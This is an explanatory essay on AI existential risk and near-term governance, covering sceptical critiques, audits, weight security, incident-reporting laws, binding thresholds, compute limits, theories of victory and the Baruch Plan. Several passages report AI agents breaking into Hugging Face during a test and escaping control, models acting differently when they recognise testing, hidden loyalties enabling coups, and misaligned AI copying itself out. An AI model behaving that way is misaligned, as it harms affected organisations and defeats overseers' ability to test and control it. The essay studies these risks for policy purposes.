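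Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) discuss Thorstad's argument in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none considered what advanced AI would need, such as chips, data centres, money and political support. Many papers assumed that AI would become conscious, or moved from test scores to claims about general intelligence without explaining the step. The reviewers also object to using probabilities, because a precise number makes a guess look like science. The papers they reviewed give little reason to trust such numbers. One suggested that AI systems built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

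Their final objection is that politicians have limited time, and dramatic stories about extinction can distract them from surveillance, the power of large technology companies and other present harms. Companies may also benefit from these stories, which make their products sound very powerful.

### What the replies and recent evidence settle

Bareis and colleagues make a good case that much of the academic literature is weak. But they go too far in concluding that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", because a bad argument for a danger does not show that the danger is small. They searched two databases in September 2024 and acknowledge that this missed work published elsewhere. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, does not require AI to be conscious.

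Cappelen and colleagues add that optimists speculate too, because anyone who rejects stories of destruction still has to explain how humanity will survive. This is a fair challenge to people who are certain that nothing will go wrong, but it shouldn't shift the whole burden of proof onto optimists, since many imagined disasters have never happened. They also respond to arguments about limits on intelligence by saying that a technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years to protect humanity, and that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be a threat even if none was superintelligent.

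Events in 2026 make some sceptical arguments much harder to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI's models later defeated a hardened test network that experts had expected to survive the year. The claim that AI can pursue long plans only in games is no longer plausible. Slow adoption would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during a test, before any customer had used the agents in that role.

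The same events don't settle the larger questions. The agents made little effort to gain lasting power, and people contained them within days, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect. AI systems still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Past progress can't show whether progress will continue. The evidence on adoption is mixed too. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), some people now let AI agents answer their emails and negotiate contracts, although the agents still make errors. That is fast adoption, but giving AI these tasks is much less risky than giving it control of a power grid.

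### Which disagreements would change policy?

People who agree about the danger may still want different policies. In AI Impacts' survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they split almost evenly over the speed of development. About 34% preferred a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The results may differ because of the events of 2026, or only because the surveys asked different people different questions.

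Cheap precautions make sense across a wide range of estimates. Suppose one official puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 20%. With eight billion people alive, a measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 80,000 lives on average by the first official's estimate and 16 million by the second's. Both could justify spending a few billion dollars on it. Better security at AI companies and outside investigation of accidents might be such measures, and they would also help with present harms.

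The two officials would probably disagree about a long worldwide pause. Suppose it halved the risk but delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million people. The first official would expect the pause to save 4 million lives, fewer than the delay would lose, while the second would expect it to save 800 million. The second official would probably still favor the pause if their estimate of the risk were 10% rather than 20%. Bareis and colleagues would object that nobody knows how much any policy would reduce the risk. They are right, and this uncertainty is another reason to prefer measures that also do good if the risk turns out to be tiny.

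It matters more which of the four ways to survive looks most promising. If technical barriers will stop AI, governments should concentrate on ordinary harms such as misinformation. If alignment is the best hope, they should fund research into AI systems' goals, and Cappelen and colleagues think treating AI systems as partners may also help. If survival depends on oversight, governments should prioritize tools that detect and disable dangerous systems.

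Preventing a small AI disaster could make people less likely to ban the research that leads to a larger one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest using accidents and near misses to build support for a ban, and holding the whole industry responsible instead of a few careless companies. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one also prevents the harm it would do.

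## What should AI governance aim for in the near term?

A threat model is a series of steps, so one way to choose an intermediate goal is to find a step that somebody could prevent. But preventing a step in one threat model can make another threat worse, so people who agree about a measure's effects can still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of AI takeover by 20% but raise the risk of an AI-enabled coup by 30%. Someone who puts takeover at 4% and a coup at 1% would expect the measure to lower the total risk by half a percentage point. Someone who puts takeover at 1% and a coup at 4% would expect it to raise the total by one percentage point.

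*Advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's literature, traces many policy disagreements to strategic parameters like these, such as how hard alignment is and who is likely to build the most advanced systems. It also notes that researchers had done more organised work describing the problem than drafting concrete proposals.

### How to choose a goal

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2021 that few goals were clearly worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with experienced people in the field, who disagreed about most things, including whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He made exceptions for some kinds of alignment research and for making more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe and secure. Otherwise, he advised people to build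 expertise and credibility so that they could act once the right goals became clearer. He guessed that the decisive period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. If so, it may already have begun, which makes waiting for clearer goals less attractive than it was in 2021.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned the survey that Räuker and Aird carried out for Rethink Priorities. They listed 53 possible goals and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each. They also asked which goals were missing, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, and by what date respondents expected transformative AI. Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the answers only with people who request it and follow its rules on passing the information on, so the survey can't be used to settle a public argument about which goals experts prefer. One of the two researchers later pointed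 out that the survey took place before ChatGPT and that readers may find odd omissions in it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a survey is the wrong tool for finding good goals. He would start from the desired end, such as not dying because of AI, and reason backwards to what has to happen first. Critics would then attack the results, and other researchers would gather information on what options exist, with the aim of discovering goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. He sees some value in surveys, but only for learning what others in the field believe.

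Wentworth is probably right about discovery, since people answering a questionnaire will mostly repeat ideas they already have. But reasoning backwards doesn't solve Muehlhauser's problem. A researcher who thinks misaligned AI is the main obstacle will arrive at different goals from one who fears a coup, and neither can prove the other wrong. Until somebody can, it makes sense to favour goals that would help prevent the harms described in several threat models and do little harm if one of those models is mistaken.

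### What experts agreed on in 2023

Experts agree much more readily on specific precautions than on strategy. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey about 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. A majority supported 49 of the practices, and on average 85% of respondents agreed with each one. The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

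| What AI companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before releasing a model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Let third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Notify a state actor before release | 0.9 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise their work | 0.7 |
| Avoid sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies | 0.4 |

Support was weakest for practices that would make a company slow down or tell outsiders what it was doing. But company staff were more supportive than academics, with an average score across all the practices of 1.54, compared with 1.16.

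Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their survey increased agreement. Two people who both want third-party audits can disagree about who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens if the model fails. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per practice for anyone who answered all 50. The researchers also chose the experts themselves, partly based on availability. The results are a useful record of what people in the field found reasonable in 2023, but they provide little evidence that any of these practices would work.

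### Outside audits and evaluation

In Cotra's takeover story, a company releases a model that only appears to be safe. Independent evaluators might catch such a model because they have less money and pride at stake than its developers. They can also find dangerous abilities before criminals use them. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, to prevent coups.

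Auditors can only judge what a company lets them see. METR, for example, could not run the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

A partly effective audit could do harm if it makes customers trust models too much. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and auditors catch 6 of them. If customers then trust audited models enough to give them three times as much access to important systems, the remaining 4 could do as much damage as 12 would have done before. Rewards for passing an audit can also make audits less reliable. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models, so developers would have had a financial reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

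On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. But the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings could therefore hire a different auditor the following year.

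The companies have at least agreed to deadlines for hiring outside auditors (31 December 2026) and having minimum internal standards (31 January 2027), according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will "aim" to hold their first review by 31 January 2027 as well.

Some governments are making outside checks compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. These compliance audits normally check whether a company has followed its rules, so a company with weak rules could pass even if its model were dangerous.

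### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting the weights therefore blocks one way an attacker could get access to a dangerous model, and makes it harder for a misaligned AI system to copy itself to outside computers.

Good security can also make it easier for a company to be cautious. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be ahead. If a rival steals its best model, the lead disappears and the company has a strong reason to skip the tests.

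Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it more extensive access to the best models than the US government has. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. He counts this among the measures popular in both parties, and thinks some of those measures could win 70 or more of the Senate's 100 votes.

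As long as freely downloadable models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking, even perfect security for the closed models won't keep a given level of hacking ability from criminals for long. That security would do more to stop a rival state from stealing the newest model as soon as it exists.

Tight security also helps insiders who want exclusive access to advanced AI, because fewer people outside their group will know what the model can do. Auditors can partly solve this by testing models on the company's own computers, which doesn't require giving them a copy of the weights. The effect on rival countries is harder to manage, because a government that can no longer steal its competitor's model may fear falling behind and turn to sabotage.

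### Transparency and incident reporting

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to correct early failures before they grow into a catastrophe, but only if they hear about the failures. Incident reports let regulators and other companies learn from a failure while it is still small. Publishing safety plans makes it easier to see when a company breaks its promises. Requiring developers to disclose what their best models can do would also make it harder to plan a coup with secret AI.

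California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives government bodies ways to check it. It was the first of three state laws built on this idea. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this approach tries to solve as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

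The table compares the state laws with the EU's AI Act and the White House accord. The information on the American states comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the date EU enforcement began comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

| Rules | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Position in December 2026 |
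|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Register, and publish a safety framework and reports on models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits | Reporting required | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
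| EU AI Act | Reduce risks, use outside testers and monitor models after release | Reporting required | EU able to enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal duty | Voluntary |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not flag the incident until 19 July. That six-day delay was twice as long as New York's 72-hour deadline. Counted from 19 July, a 72-hour deadline would have run out on 22 July and a 15-day deadline on 3 August.

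Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies do send incident reports, but that her staff lack an overall picture and have learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A duty to report can even discourage monitoring, because a company that monitors its agents less will find less to report. Regulators therefore need to require good monitoring as well as reporting.

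It is also unclear which incidents the EU's law covers. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, which might exclude the Hugging Face attack because it happened during a test. A Commission official replied that the EU will not apply the rules to testing itself, but will if a model escapes the test and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Companies may challenge this reading in court.

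The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement. By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

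New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation would be 0.005% of sales. Such a company might treat the New York fine as a minor expense, though it would still have to worry about its reputation.

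The US government has also asked for reports, but its request has a weaker legal basis. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Public disclosure has risks. A detailed account of an attack may teach others how to repeat it, and news of a surprisingly capable model may make rivals hurry. Companies can avoid some of this risk by reporting sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on what it learns.

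### Binding safety thresholds

Under a transparency law, a company can take a large risk as long as it discloses the risk. Under a binding threshold, the government can stop a company from releasing a model, or even using it internally, if the model is too dangerous or the company can't show that it is safe enough. This would interrupt both misuse and takeover at the point where a dangerous model goes into use.

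Thresholds also change the incentives in a race. Rival companies, like rival countries, may each rush even though all would benefit from being careful. If the companies are in one country, its government can make them all be careful at once.

Company policies can't do this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous, once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead, but it leaves the pledge weakest when companies are competing closely.

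In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. By December, Congress was considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

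- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards, but would include independent verification of models.

The SAFE AI Act would have the best chance of preventing another incident like the Hugging Face attack, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Its main weakness is that, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. AI models took less than half that time to progress from AISI's weakly defended test networks to its hardened one.

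Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused that much harm. The government could act before one did, because the draft covers foreseeable risk, but it might struggle to prove in court that an unprecedented disaster was likely. The draft would also override some state laws, while the three bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place.

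A threshold works only if it measures the right thing. A company whose income depends on passing a test has a reason to train its models for that test, and the score may improve while the danger stays the same. A precise rule may also leave out threats its writers didn't foresee. For example, Anthropic's three sources of danger would not cover a president who used obedient AI to seize power.

None of this was law by early December. Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it would normally need. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. States may act first. On 18 November, California published recommendations for new laws, including safety standards and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With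 Framework*).

### Verifying limits on computing power

Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Chips are easier to count than ideas or skilled researchers, so computing power is a natural thing to limit. But a country that fears its rival is cheating will not keep to a limit for long, so someone must be able to check compliance. With good checks, neither side would speed up because it couldn't tell what the other was doing. They could also expose a secret project inside a company or government.

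The checks would have to be very thorough. If a country has a million advanced chips and a forbidden training run needs 50,000 of them, inspectors who can account for 95% of the chips still can't rule out such a run, because the remaining 5% would be enough for it. Better training methods would also weaken the limit over time. If developers got twice as much from each chip every year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years as it originally did.

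Existing chip controls give some idea of the difficulty. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over reports that the company's chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues describe Huang saying he had been unaware of this. If a seller can lose track of where its chips go, inspectors can't rely on sales records alone.

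Wentworth doubts that it matters much how much computing power Chinese developers can get. It would matter if the world adopted a legal regime that relied on limiting computing power, but he thinks that regime would need China's consent anyway. That is a good reason not to treat export controls as a substitute for an agreement. It is a weaker argument against working on verification, because China and the United States are both more likely to consent to limits if they can check that the other is keeping them. (Verification within a treaty involves further problems, such as protecting military secrets.)

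There has been much less progress on this goal than on transparency. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support stronger export controls and action against smuggling, and thinks these measures would help the United States negotiate a treaty with China later. But they could also convince China that the United States wants to keep it permanently behind, which would make a treaty harder to reach. A government able to see and switch off every large computing project in its country could use that power to prevent dangerous AI, or to make sure that only its allies could build it.

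### Which goals serve several threat models?

Audits and transparency help against the widest range of dangers. They also make the other goals easier to achieve, since regulators need reliable tests to set a threshold and incident reports to find out whether it works. Security and limits on computing power address fewer dangers, and both could help someone who wanted to monopolise AI.

None of the five goals does much to prevent gradual disempowerment. An obedient, secure and well-tested AI system can still replace the workers whose taxes a government needs. Anyone who thinks gradual disempowerment is the main danger should prioritize other goals, such as measuring how much influence people still have over their institutions.

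The ratings in the table are judgements based on which steps each goal interrupts. "Mixed" means the goal could reduce or increase the danger.

| Goal | AI takeover | Biological and cyber attacks | AI-enabled coups | Gradual disempowerment | Racing and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and evaluation | Strong | Strong | Strong, if auditors check for hidden loyalties | Little | Some |
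| Security of model weights | Some | Strong | Mixed | Little | Mixed |
| Transparency and incident reporting | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Mixed |
| Binding safety thresholds | Strong | Strong | Little, unless they cover use by insiders | Little | Some |
| Verified limits on computing power | Some | Little | Mixed | Little | Strong |

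## What must a theory of victory achieve?

A theory of victory has to explain how the danger ends, because audits, incident reports and good security could all work for ten years and still leave the world in danger afterward. In a 2024 essay, Convergence Analysis proposed five tests for such a theory.

### Five tests

The endgame has to be secure, meaning it keeps existential risk negligible for a very long time. Nuclear deterrence fails this test because it prevents war only while the leaders with the weapons act rationally. The endgame also has to leave options open, so that later generations can change course. A world government that banned dangerous AI and could never be removed might be perfectly secure, but it would fail this second test even if its first leaders were kind.

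The strategy for achieving victory has to be plausible. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a plan that fails this test, which is to persuade every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. The strategy must also consist of actions people can take. A technical plateau, one of Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive, doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on luck rather than on a plan people could carry out.

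The whole theory should also work across different futures. A plan that relies on governments learning from small AI accidents might succeed if ten years passed between the first serious accident and the first AI system able to overthrow a government, but it would fail if only three months passed. Convergence Analysis therefore expects a good theory to be a set of conditional plans, for example one for a slow takeoff and another for a fast one. People would then need a way to tell which future they were in while they could still switch plans.

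Passing all five tests at once is hard. Stricter enforcement makes an endgame more secure but also harder to undo. Convergence Analysis applies the tests to a moratorium on advanced AI, a single enforcing power, and a world in which defensive technology stays ahead, but does not choose among them.

### How low does the risk have to be?

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. The total risk can be much lower if the yearly risk keeps shrinking.

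| Yearly risk | Total after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Virtually 100% |
| 1% for ten years, then half as much each decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Always one in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

In the second row, more than half of the total risk comes in the first decade, and the later decades add so little that the total never passes about 18%. (It would be about 14% if the risk fell smoothly instead of dropping once a decade.)

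Toby Ord makes a similar calculation in his book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* summarises. If the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a more than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord describes this as keeping to a "risk budget" for the whole future. He doesn't think staying within this budget would take more and more effort, because institutions built now could reduce risk for many centuries, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

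*What is existential security* replies that the risk doesn't have to keep falling if it is already low enough. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. That rate is extremely low, but a reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers made aeroplanes safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody can study an existential catastrophe afterwards.

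Ord and his critic disagree about the very distant future, but if the risk is anywhere near 1% a year now, both would want it to fall enormously and soon. Convergence Analysis sets a much easier standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. At a constant rate, an expected time of 1,000 years means a risk of 0.1% a year, or almost 10% over the first century, which few people would call negligible. An endgame that only just met this standard would be better seen as a way to gain time to find a safer one.

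### The search for security from nuclear weapons

People have tried to write a theory of victory for a dangerous technology before. In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a coming arms race and argued that only international control could prevent it. By March 1946 the US State Department had a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, for a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the agency would have spread its facilities among many countries, so that a collapse of the system would leave no country at a great disadvantage. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

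Williams (2005) recounts that Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators that the great powers could not veto. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep making bombs through most of the process. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed nearly the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators.

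In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The UN's atomic commission ended in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, was much weaker, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026).

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack. Many American officials saw no need to hurry, because they expected to stay ahead for years. In one war plan, US planners assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

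The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to reach a similar endgame by threatening war. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima, he wrote that the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist that every country not closely allied with it disarm. If this took one or two wars, he thought they would be brief. Until 1947 he said publicly that the Soviet government would probably give in (Perkins, 1994, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*), but in a private letter of May 1948 he no longer expected it to do so without a war.

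Scholars still argue about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that he meant the threat to prevent a war. The Spectator (1996) reports that when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He also said in that interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

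Russell's strategy fails the plausibility test because the war would probably not have been brief. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe think Soviet forces would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Albert Einstein objected at the time that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations. Russell changed his mind after the Soviet Union developed the hydrogen bomb. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* covers the public warning he and Einstein later signed about the new weapon.

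The world got deterrence instead of international control or an American monopoly. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. No country has used one in war since 1945, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the Soviet test of 1949, there would have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

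### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI could both give their owners a decisive advantage, so rivals have a reason to race. Both start out in the hands of a few rich organisations. The table shows some important differences, drawn mostly from Zaidi and Dafoe and from Convergence Analysis.

| | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
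| Peaceful uses | Unproven | Valuable and already widespread |
| Spread | Every bomb needs scarce material | Anyone who gets a model's weights can copy them |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests | Outsiders have little to observe |
| Danger to the developer | Manageable | The system could escape control |
| Value of getting further ahead | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |
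| Evidence of the danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable disaster |

Most of these differences make AI harder to control, but the danger it poses to its own developer could make control easier. Leaders who take misalignment seriously have a reason to stop, because their own AI could turn against them. Stalin had no reason to fear that from his bombs.

Writers draw opposite lessons from the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the later SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their arsenals, as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. Both lessons are reasonable, but partial measures left thousands of warheads in place and so never produced security in Convergence Analysis's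 sense.

A proposal's plausibility can also change quickly. International ownership of uranium mines would have sounded absurd in 1940, yet six years later a version of it was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb and a terrible war. But the support was shallow, and by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. This is also only one case, and its outcome might have been different if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945.

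### A plan or a playbook?

Holden Karnofsky, then a leading funder of AI safety work, argued in 2023 that people should think about a playbook instead of a plan. A plan makes sense when doing nothing guarantees failure, as with starting a company. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety never grew, though not a good enough chance to relax. He therefore preferred a set of measures, each of which would help a little if it went fairly well and a lot if it went very well, even if the others failed.

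- **Alignment research** might produce one convincing demonstration of an AI system hiding its aims. At best, it would find a cheap method that works on systems far more capable than people.
- **Standards and monitoring** could make companies somewhat more careful even if the rules were voluntary and easy to evade. Governments might later adopt the rules and enforce them abroad.
- **A successful, careful AI company** could set an example for its rivals. With a lead of several months, it could have its AI systems do a great deal of safety research.
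- **Information security** could make stealing a model take months, which might be long enough to matter.

Karnofsky called the careful company the riskiest of the four, because helping an AI company can do great harm if its leaders turn out to be less careful than they seemed. He also disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned a significant share of the company.

The case for a playbook of separate measures is that nobody knows enough to choose one plan. Zaidi and Dafoe found that nuclear policy came mostly from "muddling through", with poor information and short-term aims. President Truman gave Baruch power over atomic policy largely because Congress liked Baruch, who then chose advisers who knew little about the subject. A strategy that requires governments to carry out a long series of steps correctly is unlikely to work under such conditions, but a playbook might.

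The case for a plan is that separate measures may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each of Karnofsky's four measures has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough, the chance of preventing a catastrophe is 94%. If all four are necessary, the chance is 6%, and even perfect security would not prevent a catastrophe if alignment research failed. Karnofsky's optimism depends on the world being closer to the first case.

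Carl Shulman raised another difficulty, which Karnofsky included in his post. If the computing power effectively available for AI grows fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can reach the leader's present level in two years. A rule that stops 15/16 of dangerous work therefore delays the danger by about two years. The rule would not end the danger, but the delay could be extremely valuable if researchers used it to solve alignment.

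The two sides partly answer different questions. Karnofsky mostly asks how to get through the arrival of powerful AI, while Convergence Analysis asks what would keep people safe for centuries afterwards. Halving a yearly risk of 1% would be a great achievement, but if the risk then stayed at 0.5% a year, the total risk over a century would still be 39%. In practice their advice overlaps, because Convergence Analysis recommends measures that support several theories of victory when none is clearly best.

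A plan and a playbook conflict when a measure helps one endgame and harms another. For instance, funding a careful AI company might help it stay ahead of reckless rivals, but also speed up the race that supporters of a moratorium want to stop. A funder with a playbook can support both the company and the campaign for a moratorium, while a funder with a plan has to ask whether each undermines the other. A plan is more useful if such conflicts are common and the default outcome is disaster. A playbook is more useful if most good measures are compatible and modest improvements are likely to be enough.

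### Whose victory?

An endgame can be safe for humanity as a whole and still be terrible for most of the people living under it. Russell imagined an international authority so strong that no country could resist it, but in September 1945 he wrote privately that he would not dream of advocating an American war to set up a "world empire". Soviet officials had reason to doubt that an international authority would differ from an American empire. The physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, one of their scientific advisers, predicted in 1946 that any international agency controlling atomic energy would in reality probably be American.

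A permanent dystopia would count as an existential catastrophe, not a victory, but people disagree about what a dystopia is. The founders of a permanent religious state might see it as salvation while most of the world sees it as a dystopia. Convergence Analysis asks who would build a powerful enforcement agency and how it would represent humanity's collective interests, and admits that it isn't clear what those interests are.

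Ord proposes that once humanity is safe, it should undertake a "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future they want before doing anything irreversible. This is fairer than letting the first group with enough power decide for everyone. But it isn't neutral, because people who are sure they already know the right way to live would see centuries of open debate as a loss. Whoever keeps the world safe during the debate might also influence its result, or refuse to give up power at the end.

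A few writers would not insist that humans survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", and he and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have argued that people should eventually make way for them. Most people would call this extinction, however impressive the machines were. Even someone who finds the idea attractive has a reason to wait, because people who stay in control of AI can still choose to make way for it later, but they can't reverse the decision once AI has replaced them.

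## Would stopping or slowing AI development work?

Stopping people from building more powerful AI is the most direct way to gain time for safety work. A pause of a few months, a delay of ten years and an indefinite ban would all do this, but they need very different amounts of control. A short pause only has to stop a few companies from training larger models. A long delay gives countries time to build secret projects, so it has to cover nearly every advanced chip in the world. An indefinite ban also has to deal with better chips and training methods, which may eventually let a small group do what now takes a huge data centre.

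| | What governments have to control | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause | The largest training runs at a few companies | Fixing a known fault, or setting up inspections |
| Long delay | Nearly all advanced chips, and the pace of AI research | Making AI safe with the help of AI that people can still control |
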